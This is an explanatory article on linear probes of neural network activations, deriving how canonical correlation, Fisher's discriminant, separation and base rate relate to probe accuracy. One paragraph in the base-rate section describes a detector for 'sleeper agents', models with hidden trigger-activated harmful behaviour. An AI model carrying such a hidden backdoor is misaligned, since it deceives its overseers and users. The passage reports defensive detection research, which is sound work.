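# Linear probe accuracy as a measure of how strongly a neural representation encodes a binary property

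## Linear probes, binary labels and three meanings of "encoded"

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the network's input, such as whether a sentence is positive in tone or whether a photograph shows a dog. If the classifier does well on examples it was not trained on, the property can be recovered from a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers have used such classifiers for about a decade to compare layers and models, and they often take a probe's accuracy as a measure of how strongly the network encodes the property. For a property with only two values, the canonical correlation, an older statistic, serves a closely related purpose. The relation between the two can be derived mathematically, and it shows when accuracy can indicate the strength of encoding and when it mostly reflects the mix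 of labels or the number of examples.

### Reading sentiment from one layer

Suppose a researcher has several thousand sentences from restaurant reviews and knows whether the sentiment of each is positive or negative. A language model splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researcher picks one layer and reduces its output to a single vector per sentence. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes two usual ways of doing this: keeping the vector at one chosen token, often the last, or averaging over all the tokens. The resulting vector of p activations, x, is the sentence's representation. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, use "representation" to mean the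 whole table of inputs by neurons, of which x is one row.

The researcher then looks for p weights w and a constant b such that the score

s = wᵀx + b

comes out above zero for positive sentences and below zero for negative ones. Logistic regression, a common method, turns the score into a probability and picks the weights under which the known labels are most probable. The language model stays frozen throughout, and only the p + 1 numbers in the probe change. Finally the researcher runs the probe on fresh sentences, and the share it classifies correctly is the held-out accuracy.

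The term "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image networks. They compared these probes to thermometers placed in many spots at once, because the probes take readings without influencing the model. The practice is slightly older. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it through papers, starting in 2015, that tested whether a classifier could extract properties such as syntactic categories or sentence length from a layer's activations, and they say this work flourished between 2016 and 2019. Researchers still use probes. For example, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, trained logistic-regression probes on several language models to detect a wrong intermediate result planted in an arithmetic problem,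 and they describe linear decodability as the standard way to make "encoded" precise.

### Base rate, means and covariances

The base rate π is the share of inputs for which the property holds. If 90% of the review sentences are positive, π = 0.9, and a probe that ignores the activations and always answers "positive" is right 90% of the time. An accuracy of 90% is therefore no improvement on that probe when π = 0.9, but it is well above the 50% that the same probe would get when π = 0.5.

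Next, we average the representations of all positive sentences to get μ₁ and those of all negative sentences to get μ₀. The mean difference, d = μ₁ − μ₀, points from the centre of the negative cluster to the centre of the positive one. Sometimes d alone makes a good probe. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. The detector used the mean difference between activations on contrasting prompts, and these prompts could be unrelated to the hidden behaviour. It reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input scored higher than a random untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

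Clusters usually overlap more than that, and then the spread around the centres matters as much as the distance between them. To get the within-class covariance Σ_w, subtract from each representation the mean of its own class and record how the remainders vary. The diagonal of this p × p matrix holds the variance of each activation, and the other entries show how pairs of activations rise and fall together. In symbols,

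Σ_w = πΣ₁ + (1−π)Σ₀,

where Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariances inside the two classes. Topic, sentence length and writing style all end up in Σ_w, since they move the activations around whatever the sentiment.

The total covariance Σ ignores the labels and measures spread around the overall mean. That mean is πμ₁ + (1−π)μ₀, so the positive centre lies at (1−π)d from it and the negative centre at −πd. Weighting each displacement by the size of its class gives π(1−π)²ddᵀ + (1−π)π²ddᵀ, which simplifies to π(1−π)ddᵀ, and so

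Σ = Σ_w + π(1−π)ddᵀ.

Here ddᵀ is the matrix whose (i, j) entry is dᵢdⱼ. The gap between the classes adds most to the total when the classes are the same size.

All of these quantities describe the full population of sentences, but the researcher has to estimate them from only n labelled examples. This gets harder as the dimension-to-sample ratio γ = p/n grows. With 2,048 activations and 4,000 sentences, γ is about 0.51, and the researcher has to estimate some 2.1 million distinct entries in the covariance matrix from those 4,000 sentences. The ratio is higher in the study by Goel and colleagues, where the models have between 2,048 and 4,096 activations per layer and the dataset has 1,400 problem traces. Even if every trace goes into training, γ is between about 1.5 and 2.9. Some layers that Alain and Bengio wanted to probe had a few million features, and they warned that a probe with too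 many features may overfit, which would make its readings meaningless.

### What "encoded" can claim

The weakest meaning of "encoded" is that some function of the activations, however complicated, recovers the label. Mutual information, I(x; y), measures this as the number of bits by which knowing the representation x reduces uncertainty about the label y. It is zero when x and y are independent and can reach one bit for a balanced yes/no label.

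The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that a layer computed from the previous layer cannot hold more information about the label than the previous layer held, so mutual information with the label cannot increase with depth. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image network that sorts pictures into a thousand categories, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last block. Deeper layers put the information already present into a more usable form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the image. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

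In the sentiment example, the inequality applies to the layer as a whole, but the vector at a single token can gain information with depth because attention brings in information from other positions. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, make the corresponding point about short stretches of sound in a speech model.

A stronger claim is that a linear function recovers the label. This can fail completely where the weaker claim holds. Imagine two activations that each take the values +1 and −1, with all four combinations equally common, and suppose a sentence is positive exactly when the two agree. Multiplying them recovers the label every time. But the class means coincide, so d = 0, and no weighted sum of the two activations has any correlation with the label. (A straight line can still classify three of the four combinations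 correctly, an early hint that accuracy and correlation are different things.)

Something similar seems to have happened with OthelloGPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% in a middle layer. Colour follows from ownership and whose turn it is, by the same agree-or-disagree rule as in the toy case. A model can therefore contain all the information needed to work out the colour without having a direction for it.

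A natural measure for the linear claim is the separation Δ, defined by Δ² = dᵀΣ_w⁻¹d. It is the distance between the class means in units of the within-class spread, so a gap between the means adds little to Δ along directions in which the activations vary widely within each class.

The strongest claim is that the network uses the property to produce its output. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Goel and colleagues' probes detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98 but were close to chance at predicting whether it would make the final answer wrong. This suggests that the models may not have used the signal, but the comparison did not involve altering the activations. Determining whether the models used it would take a separate experiment that does.

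From here on, "encoded" means the linear claim, which Lee and colleagues state in a falsifiable form. Given a model, a location inside it, a property, a distribution of inputs, a loss function and a tolerance ε, the property counts as linearly represented if some linear map keeps the expected loss at or below ε. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is one minus the accuracy, so a probe whose true accuracy is 84% establishes the claim for ε = 0.16. It does not refute the claim for ε = 0.10, because the researcher may have missed a better linear map. Barez and colleagues therefore consider it a misuse of probing to infer from low accuracy that a property is absent.

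### Strength needs a scale

The definition by Lee and colleagues gives only a yes or a no for each tolerance. Barez and colleagues accept "comparing encoding strength across layers" as a proper use of probes, and that comparison needs a unit of strength. The choice of unit matters, as an example with a single activation shows. The activation averages 3 on positive sentences and 1 on negative ones, and it is normally distributed with variance 1 within each class. We can then compare a balanced collection of sentences with one in which only a tenth are positive.

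| | π = 0.5 | π = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separation Δ | 2 | 2 |
| Total variance | 2 | 1.36 |
| Correlation between activation and label | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy of the best threshold | 84% | 93% |
| Accuracy of always giving the commoner label | 50% | 90% |

The network is the same in both columns. Its separation is unchanged, the correlation is lower and the accuracy is higher, so a researcher could report that the encoding is unchanged, weaker or stronger, depending on which measure they chose. Comparing layers on one fixed set of sentences avoids this problem because π stays the same. The problem usually arises when comparing two properties or two datasets.

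Barez and colleagues describe another measure of encoding, proposed by Voita and Titov, which scores probes by description length. Under this measure, a property is more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it, so the score depends on the probe's simplicity as well as its accuracy. Separation, correlation and accuracy are more closely related to one another, and for a binary label, canonical correlation links them.

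### Canonical correlation comes to neural networks

Harold Hotelling introduced canonical correlation analysis in 1936 as a way of relating two sets of variables measured on the same cases. Call the sets x and y. The method looks for a weighted sum of each such that the two sums correlate as highly as possible. In the notation of covariances, following Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, it maximises

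ρ = wᵀΣ_xy v / √(wᵀΣ_xx w · vᵀΣ_yy v)

over the weights w and v, where Σ_xy holds the covariances between the two sets and Σ_xx and Σ_yy those inside each. The largest value is the first canonical correlation. The method then looks for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until the smaller set runs out of variables.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, used canonical correlation analysis to compare deep representations. Neuron 12 in one network has no counterpart in another, but the method doesn't require matching neurons, because canonical correlations stay the same when either set of activations is shifted by a constant or transformed by an invertible linear map. They compared layers during training with their final state and found that layers near the input broadly settle first.

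They also correlated the layers of an image network with its logits, the raw output scores for individual classes, and found that sensitivity to fire trucks developed earlier than sensitivity to particular dog breeds. In a later version of their paper, Alain and Bengio noted the similarity to their own probes. The methods are similar, but a logit is the network's own output, whereas a probe normally predicts a label from outside the network.

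In their 2021 study of wav2vec 2.0, a speech model trained on unlabelled recordings, Pasad and colleagues wanted to avoid trained classifiers because of the overhead and because results depend in unclear ways on the classifier's design. They used canonical correlation for continuous quantities such as spectrogram features. For the identity of speech sounds and words, they grouped the activations into clusters and estimated the mutual information between the clusters and the labels. In *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) dropped the clusters. They coded each label as a vector of zeros with a single 1 and ran canonical correlation between that code and each layer of eleven models, with 39 speech sounds and 500 words as labels.

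They also learned the weights on one part of the data and reported correlations on another, and noted that the earlier study had in effect reported scores on its training data. Across ten pairings of model and task, a layer's canonical-correlation score for words had an average rank correlation of 0.90 with its performance on practical tasks such as speech recognition. There were exceptions, such as two late layers of one model that scored a decent 0.6 for speech sounds even though the speech recognisers trained on them never converged.

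Using hundreds of words as labels gives many canonical correlations, which these speech studies combined with a weighted average that Morcos and colleagues devised to keep noisy directions from lowering the score. The code for a yes/no label has two columns, but the second is always one minus the first, so there is only one independent variable and one canonical correlation, with nothing to average. For sentiment, this correlation, ρ, is the highest that any weighted sum of the p activations has with the label, and the weights that achieve it point in the same direction as Fisher's linear discriminant.

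## Why canonical correlation with a binary label is Fisher's discriminant

Fisher (1936) introduced the linear discriminant in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*. He had four measurements on each of a number of irises and wanted the weighted sum that best separated one species from another. His criterion, which does not use correlation, compared the gap between the species' averages on that sum with the spread of the sum within each species. In the same year, Hotelling published canonical correlation analysis, a method for relating two sets of variables that makes no mention of classes. When one of the two sets is a yes/no label, both methods give the same weights, and a short formula converts one method's result into the other's.

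### One label leaves one set of weights

Let the label y be 1 for a positive sentence and 0 for a negative one. The second set of variables then contains only y, and multiplying y by a positive constant does not change its correlation with any other variable, so only the p weights on the activations are left to choose. The canonical correlation is therefore a multiple correlation, which is the highest correlation between one variable and any weighted sum of several others.

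To find it we need two facts about y. Its variance is π(1−π), and its covariance with the representation is

Cov(x, y) = E[xy] − E[x]E[y] = πμ₁ − π(πμ₁ + (1−π)μ₀) = π(1−π)d.

So the covariance of each activation with the label is that activation's own gap between the class means, times a constant that is the same for all activations. The correlation of a weighted sum wᵀx with the label is then

r(w) = π(1−π)wᵀd / √(wᵀΣw · π(1−π)) = √(π(1−π)) · wᵀd / √(wᵀΣw).

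Doubling w doubles both the top and the bottom of this fraction, so only the direction of w matters. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the best one. It implies that

(wᵀd)² ≤ (wᵀΣw)(dᵀΣ⁻¹d),

with equality exactly when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹d. The canonical direction is therefore Σ⁻¹d, and the squared canonical correlation is

ρ² = π(1−π) dᵀΣ⁻¹d.

### From the total covariance to the within-class covariance

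Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the modern form of Fisher's method, has the direction Σ_w⁻¹d. This is the same direction as Σ⁻¹d, even though Σ also contains the gap between the classes. Changing a covariance matrix generally changes the direction we get by applying its inverse to a vector. The direction stays the same here because Σ and Σ_w differ by a multiple of ddᵀ, which is built from the same vector d that the inverse multiplies.

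The Sherman–Morrison identity makes this precise. For an invertible covariance matrix A and a positive constant c,

(A + c ddᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − c A⁻¹ddᵀA⁻¹ / (1 + c dᵀA⁻¹d).

Put A = Σ_w and c = π(1−π), so that the left side is Σ⁻¹, and multiply both sides by d. The product dᵀΣ_w⁻¹d is Δ² by definition, which leaves

Σ⁻¹d = Σ_w⁻¹d − [cΔ² / (1 + cΔ²)] Σ_w⁻¹d = Σ_w⁻¹d / (1 + cΔ²).

The denominator is a positive number, so the two vectors differ in length and share a direction. Substituting this into the expression for ρ² gives

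ρ² = π(1−π)Δ² / (1 + π(1−π)Δ²),

which for balanced classes is Δ²/(4 + Δ²).

Putting Δ = 2 and base rates of 0.5 and 0.1 into this formula reproduces the correlations of 0.71 and 0.51 in the earlier example with a single activation. We can also solve the formula for the separation,

Δ² = ρ² / [π(1−π)(1−ρ²)],

so a paper that reports ρ and the base rate has in effect reported Δ as well. The scales are very different, though. With balanced classes, separations of 1, 2, 4 and 10 correspond to correlations of 0.45, 0.71, 0.89 and 0.98. Near the top of the range, a small rise in ρ can stand for a large rise in separation.

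Stuetzle (1993), in the course notes *Connections between Canonical Correlation Analysis, Linear Discriminant Analysis, and Optimal Scaling*, derives the same direction without inverting the covariance matrix of the activations. The variance of any weighted sum of the activations splits into a between-class part B and a within-class part W. The sum's squared correlation with the label is B/(B + W), the between-class share of the variance, which equals 1/(1 + W/B). Fisher's criterion is B/W. The squared correlation rises whenever B/W rises, so the same weights maximise both. This is the simplest explanation of the equivalence I have found. It also covers probes with poor weights, since the weighted sum with the higher squared correlation of any two also has the higher B/W.

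The largest value that B/W can take is π(1−π)Δ². Both methods amount to eigenvalue problems, and this value is the eigenvalue on the LDA side, while ρ² is the eigenvalue on the canonical-correlation side. In those terms the formula becomes

λ_CCA = λ_LDA / (1 + λ_LDA).

In *Optimized Feature Space Learning for Generating Efficient Binary Codes for Image Retrieval*, Jose, Ottlik and colleagues (2020) state the relation in this form and credit the statistician Maurice Bartlett with first proving the equivalence in 1938. In *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Canonical Correlation Analysis*, Bach and Jordan (2005) derive it from the canonical-correlation side. They write S_W for the within-class covariance and S_B for the between-class covariance, which for two classes is π(1−π)ddᵀ. Canonical correlation with class labels requires solving S_Bβ = λ(S_W + S_B)β. Collecting the S_B terms and dividing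 by 1−λ gives S_Bβ = [λ/(1−λ)]S_Wβ, which is Fisher's problem with Bartlett's relation inverted.

### No normal distribution required

The derivation above uses only the base rate, the class means and the class covariances. Textbooks often introduce LDA by assuming that the activations in each class are normally distributed and that the two classes have the same covariance, but the derivation needs neither assumption. Σ_w is a weighted average of the class covariances, so it is defined even when they differ. The two directions would still coincide if the activations were heavily skewed, or zero for most sentences. Bach and Jordan's main result concerns a model with normally distributed variables, but their argument about LDA uses only the covariance matrices.

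The derivation requires Σ_w to be invertible, which it isn't when estimated from fewer examples than activations. Normality becomes important when we convert ρ into accuracy, because two pairs of clusters can have the same means and covariances but overlap by different amounts.

Many probes use logistic regression. If the classes are normal with a shared covariance, the log-odds of a positive label are a linear function of the activations with weights Σ_w⁻¹d, so logistic regression approaches the LDA direction as the number of examples grows. For other distributions it can converge to a different direction, in which case a logistic probe gives only an approximate estimate of canonical correlation.

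### Least squares gives the same direction

A researcher could also treat the label as an ordinary number and choose w and b to minimise the average squared difference between wᵀx + b and y. Setting the derivatives to zero gives Σw = Cov(x, y), and hence

w = π(1−π)Σ⁻¹d = [π(1−π) / (1 + π(1−π)Δ²)] Σ_w⁻¹d.

This is again the LDA direction, multiplied by a constant.

Fisher (1938), in *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements*, proved this for samples. With N₁ objects in one class and N₂ in the other, he coded the label as N₂/(N₁+N₂) for the first class and −N₁/(N₁+N₂) for the second, so that the codes summed to zero over the sample and differed by one. An ordinary regression on this label produced the coefficients of his discriminant up to a constant factor. He also noticed that R², the share of the label's variance explained by the regression, equals the difference between the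 two classes' average fitted values. In the notation used here, dᵀw = π(1−π)dᵀΣ⁻¹d = ρ². A least-squares probe with ρ² = 0.41 therefore scores positive sentences 0.41 higher on average than negative ones, on a scale where perfect prediction would give a difference of 1.

Fisher wanted to connect his discriminant to Hotelling's 1931 significance test and to the distance between populations that P. C. Mahalanobis had been developing since 1927. He showed that Hotelling's statistic T² equals nR²/(1−R²), where n is the total number of objects minus two. In a large sample T²/n is close to π(1−π)Δ², so Fisher's equation gives the same relation between ρ and Δ as before. His example compares fifty plants of *Iris versicolor* with fifty of *Iris setosa*. The ratio R²/(1−R²) is 26.3, so the correlation between the discriminant and the species label is 0.98 and the separation Δ is about 10.

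The least-squares probe and LDA share a direction but can have different thresholds. The least-squares probe usually labels a sentence positive when its fitted value exceeds one half, while LDA with normal classes puts the threshold where the two labels are equally probable. Both thresholds lie halfway between the class means when the classes are balanced, but they differ when the classes are unequal. For the single activation with class means of 3 and 1 and a variance of 1 within each class, if a tenth of the sentences are positive, the threshold is 3.1 for LDA and 4.2 for the least-squares probe. LDA then finds 46% of the positive sentences and the least-squares probe finds 11%. This difference comes entirely from the thresholds, since both methods rank the sentences identically and therefore have the same correlation with the label and the same AUROC.

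### More than two classes

If the researcher adds neutral sentences as a third class, two canonical correlations replace the single ρ. In general, K classes produce K − 1 of them, or p, the number of activations, if that is smaller. Bartlett's relation holds for each one separately. To describe the strength of encoding with one number, the researcher must then combine them, and the choice of scale affects the result. Jose and colleagues report that when networks are trained to maximise the sum of the LDA eigenvalues, which have no upper limit, training tends to push well-separated classes further apart while the other eigenvalues stay near zero. Squared canonical correlations cannot exceed 1, so one well-separated class cannot dominate their sum as easily.

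The link to least squares also becomes more complicated, because the solution depends on how the researcher codes the classes. *A Least Squares Formulation for Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Sun, Ji and Ye, 2008) treats the harder case in which one input can carry several labels. It shows that least squares with a suitably scaled label matrix agrees with canonical correlation up to a rotation, if the training examples are linearly independent before centring. This condition tends to hold when there are more features than examples, but then every canonical correlation on the training data equals 1. In the paper's tests on images of gene expression in fruit flies, the two methods performed identically, as the theorem predicts, but their average AUROC on new images was only 0.53 to 0.55. *On the Equivalence of Linear Discriminant Analysis and Least Squares Regression* (Nie, Chen and colleagues,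 2024) establishes the link between LDA and least squares without such a condition, for the simpler case of several mutually exclusive classes.

### Why a neuron with no class difference gets weight

In a two-class example, a layer has two neurons and the dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. Within each class, both neurons have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Neuron 1's average activation is one unit higher for positive sentences, while neuron 2's is the same in both classes, so the difference in class means is d = (1, 0).

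The matrix Σ_w has ones on its diagonal and 0.8 in the other two places. Its determinant is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and therefore

Σ_w⁻¹d = (1, −0.8) / 0.36 = (2.78, −2.22).

The LDA weights are proportional to (1, −0.8). Multiplying the weights by dᵀ, before any rescaling, gives Δ² = 2.78. For balanced classes, ρ is then √(2.78/6.78) = 0.64.

| Weights on the two neurons | Gap between class means | Standard deviation within a class | Correlation with the label |
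|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the mean difference | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| (0, 1), neuron 2 alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −0.8), LDA | 1 | 0.6 | 0.64 |

Neuron 2 doesn't distinguish the classes by itself, yet its weight is nearly as large in magnitude as neuron 1's. Suppose that both neurons respond to sentence length, but only neuron 1 also responds to sentiment. Long sentences then raise neuron 1's activation regardless of sentiment, and neuron 2 can be used to estimate by how much. Within a class, the best linear prediction of neuron 1's deviation from its mean is 0.8 times neuron 2's deviation. Subtracting this prediction leaves the gap between the class means at one unit and cuts the within-class standard deviation from 1 to 0.6.

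Neuroscientists face the same situation when they train classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example in which one channel records a brain signal plus a heartbeat and a second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so their weights are equal in size and opposite in sign. The second channel's weight is as large as the first's even though it records no brain signal, so a surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

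Weights on uninformative channels can also be positive, and larger than those on informative ones. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, the class means differ by 3 on the first channel and not at all on the second, but LDA gives the second channel twice the weight of the first because the noise in the two channels is correlated. The correlation with the label is 0.92 for the LDA score and 0.83 for the first channel alone. The squares of both correlations agree with Δ²/(4 + Δ²), with Δ² computed from the example's means and covariances.

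Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and distinguish them from a pattern, which describes how strongly, and with what sign, each channel reflects the signal that the filter extracts. For a single filter w, the pattern is

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw).

Inserting w = Σ⁻¹d cancels the covariance matrix in the numerator and leaves a multiple of d. In the two-neuron layer, the filter is proportional to (1, −0.8) and the pattern to (1, 0), which correctly shows that only neuron 1 differs between the classes. A researcher can therefore find the pattern for LDA, least squares and canonical correlation with a binary label by subtracting one class mean from the other, without fitting a probe.

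The same distinction matters for probes of language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning and inserted each into a run in which the model had to answer the same question directly. They labelled each state by whether the model then answered correctly, and trained penalised logistic probes to predict this label from the state. The average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.84 for one model and 0.80 for the other. To alter the model's activations, however, they used directions built from the average states of the two classes, computed separately for each question, rather than the probe weights. Following Haufe and colleagues, they reason that a classifier's weights also serve to cancel noise and so do not, in general, point along the difference between the classes.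 They report that this is true of their own probes.

### Invertible linear maps and low-variance directions

Suppose we replace every representation x by x′ = Mx + a, where M is an invertible p × p matrix and a is a constant vector. This could be a rotation, a change of units for some neurons, or any mixing of the activations that we could undo. The mean difference becomes Md and the within-class covariance becomes MΣ_wMᵀ, so the new squared separation is

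dᵀMᵀ(MΣ_wMᵀ)⁻¹Md = dᵀΣ_w⁻¹d = Δ².

The base rate doesn't change, so ρ doesn't either. The weights become (Mᵀ)⁻¹w, which exactly offsets the change in the activations, so every sentence keeps its score up to a constant.

Because of this invariance, a layer that only applied an invertible linear map to its input vector would leave ρ and Δ unchanged. If ρ rises from one layer to the next, the layer must have done something else, such as applying a nonlinear step or bringing in information from other tokens. A fall in ρ can also come from a linear map that discards dimensions.

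A probe that uses the mean difference as its weights lacks this property. If we replace neuron 1 in the two-neuron layer with x₁ − 0.8x₂ and leave neuron 2 as it is, the change is invertible and d is still (1, 0), but the two activations are now uncorrelated within each class. The mean-difference probe's correlation with the label rises from 0.45 to 0.64. Comparing layers with such probes would therefore partly measure how correlated the neurons in each layer are.

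The price of invariance is that ρ and Δ ignore how large a signal is in absolute terms. To see this, take the principal axes of Σ_w, which are perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_p along which the activations are uncorrelated within a class. If σⱼ² is the within-class variance along vⱼ, then

Δ² = Σⱼ (vⱼᵀd)² / σⱼ²,

where the sum runs over all p axes. A gap of 0.01 along an axis with a standard deviation of 0.005 adds as much to Δ² as a gap of 20 along an axis with a standard deviation of 10.

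In the two-neuron layer, both neurons rise together along the first axis, which has a variance of 1.8, and one rises as the other falls along the second, which has a variance of 0.2. The mean difference has equal components along both axes. The first axis contributes 0.28 to Δ² and the second contributes 2.5, so the second accounts for nine-tenths of the squared separation but only one-tenth of the within-class variance. If the researcher compressed the activations by keeping only the high-variance axis, ρ would drop from 0.64 to 0.25.

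The canonical correlation can therefore be high even when the property accounts for very little of the activity in a layer. Neither ρ nor Δ shows whether later layers are sensitive to such a low-variance direction. When there are few examples relative to the number of activation dimensions, the sample covariance understates the smallest variances, and dividing by them inflates the apparent separation. A ridge penalty limits this inflation by adding a constant to every variance, but the result then depends on the units and coordinates of the activations.

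## When canonical correlation can be converted into accuracy

Converting ρ into the separation Δ requires only the base rate, but accuracy also depends on the shape of the two clusters. The conversion to accuracy is exact when each class has a normal distribution, the two covariances are equal, and the researcher knows the means and the covariance instead of estimating them.

### Normal classes with a shared covariance

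LDA gives each sentence the score wᵀx, with weights w = Σ_w⁻¹d. The mean scores of the two classes differ by wᵀd = dᵀΣ_w⁻¹d = Δ², and the variance of the scores within each class, wᵀΣ_w w, is also Δ². Dividing every score by Δ therefore gives a within-class variance of 1 and a gap of Δ between the means. Weighted sums of jointly normal variables are normal, so the p activations reduce to two bell curves of equal width with centres Δ apart.

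Put the threshold halfway between the centres. A positive sentence then gets the right label unless its score falls more than Δ/2 below the average for its class. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, the probability of a right answer is Φ(Δ/2), and by symmetry it is the same for negative sentences. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the two classes, is therefore

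balanced accuracy = Φ(Δ/2).

Wang and Jiang (2018), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, give the same result as an error rate of Φ(−Δ/2), the lowest any classifier can reach when the classes are equally common. A nonlinear probe can't do better, because the log-odds of the label are a linear function of the activations. A probe that must estimate the means and covariance from examples will on average fall below this oracle accuracy. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, write δ for half the mean difference, so their √(δᵀΣ_w⁻¹δ) equals Δ/2 and needs no further halving before Φ is applied.

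For balanced classes, the relation between ρ and Δ gives Δ/2 = ρ/√(1−ρ²), and so

accuracy = Φ(ρ/√(1−ρ²)).

The AUROC needs one more step. Draw a random positive sentence and a random negative one and subtract their scores. The difference is normal with mean Δ and variance 2, since the two variances add up, and it is above zero with probability

AUROC = Φ(Δ/√2).

| ρ (balanced classes) | Δ | Accuracy | AUROC |
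|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 54% | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 62% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 72% | 0.79 |
| 0.71 | 2.00 | 84% | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 4.13 | 98% | 0.998 |

When the correlation is low, accuracy rises by about 4 percentage points for each 0.1 of correlation. At ρ = 0.9, accuracy is already close to its maximum, so raising ρ to 0.95 adds less than two points, although the separation grows from 4.1 to 6.1.

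### What the base rate changes

When one label is rarer, the most accurate threshold moves away from the midpoint and towards the centre of the rarer class, sometimes past it. Measure the standardised score s from the midpoint, so that the class averages are ±Δ/2. The log-odds of a positive label are then Δs + log(π/(1−π)), and the best rule answers "positive" when s exceeds

t = (1/Δ) log((1−π)/π).

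The rule misses a positive sentence when its score is below t and wrongly accepts a negative one when its score is above t. Weighting the two kinds of mistake by how common the classes are gives the error rate that Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, state for any base rate:

error = πΦ(t − Δ/2) + (1−π)Φ(−t − Δ/2).

At Δ = 2 the formula gives the following values.

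| π | ρ | Accuracy of the best threshold | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Positives found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 84% | 50% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 87% | 75% | 67% |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 96% | 95% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 99.05% | 99% | 10% |

In every row the AUROC is 0.92 and the balanced accuracy at the midpoint threshold is 84%. As in the earlier example with a single activation, accuracy rises and ρ falls even though the representation of each class stays the same.

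The formula Φ(ρ/√(1−ρ²)) holds only for balanced classes. With ρ = 0.40 from the third row, it gives 67%, far from both that row's 96% accuracy and its 84% balanced accuracy. For other base rates, the formula is Φ(ρ/(2√(π(1−π)(1−ρ²)))), which gives the correct balanced accuracy of 84%. It is also a mistake to compute balanced accuracy at the threshold that maximises ordinary accuracy. At π = 0.05, that threshold is 1.47, above the positive class mean of 1, and balanced accuracy there is only 66%.

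*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) argues more broadly that accuracy is meaningful only when both kinds of error are equally harmful and the base rate is stable. The paper is about decisions such as criminal sentencing, where wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release are not equally harmful. A researcher measuring a representation doesn't have to weigh such harms, but still needs a stable base rate for accuracy to be meaningful.

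### Three distributions that break the formula

Suppose now that the classes are balanced but not normal. In each of these examples one or two activations are enough.

**Adjacent uniform classes.** Suppose the activation is uniform between 0 and 1 for negative sentences and between 1 and 2 for positive ones. A threshold at 1 classifies every sentence correctly. The means differ by 1 and the variance within each class is 1/12, so Δ² = 12 and ρ² = 12/16 = 0.75. The normal formula gives 96% for this correlation, which is close to the true accuracy of 100%. But the correlation can be much lower while accuracy stays at 100%. Suppose a positive sentence has an activation of 0.001 with probability 0.99 and 100 with probability 0.01, and a negative sentence has −0.001 and −100 with the same probabilities. The sign of the activation always gives the label, but ρ is about 0.1. The rare large values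 inflate the variance, which lowers the correlation, but they do not reduce accuracy because they lie on the correct side of the threshold.

A rare extreme value can make the correlation zero even when a probe is accurate. For example, an activation might always be 0 for negative sentences, while for positive ones it is −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1. Both class means are then 0, so Δ and ρ are 0 and the normal formula gives an accuracy of 50%. But a threshold at −½, with everything below it labelled positive, correctly classifies all the negative sentences and 90% of the positive ones, for an overall accuracy of 95%. If the rare value becomes rarer and moves further out so that the mean stays at 0, accuracy approaches 100%.

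In the earlier exclusive-or example, two activations, each +1 or −1, are equal for positive sentences and opposite for negative ones. The class means coincide here too, but a straight line can still classify 75% of the sentences correctly.

| Example | ρ | Normal formula | Best linear threshold | Best AUROC of a linear score | Best nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent uniform classes | 0.87 | 96% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
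| Rare value on the wrong side | 0 | 50% | 95% | 0.90 | 100% |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 50% | 75% | 0.50 | 100% |

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that some linear scores can still be informative under AUROC when the class means are equal, as the rare-value example shows. In the exclusive-or example, however, the scores in each class are symmetric around zero for any choice of weights, so a random positive sentence outranks a random negative one exactly half the time (counting ties as half). AUROC is therefore at chance for every linear probe in that example, even though accuracy detects some information about the property.

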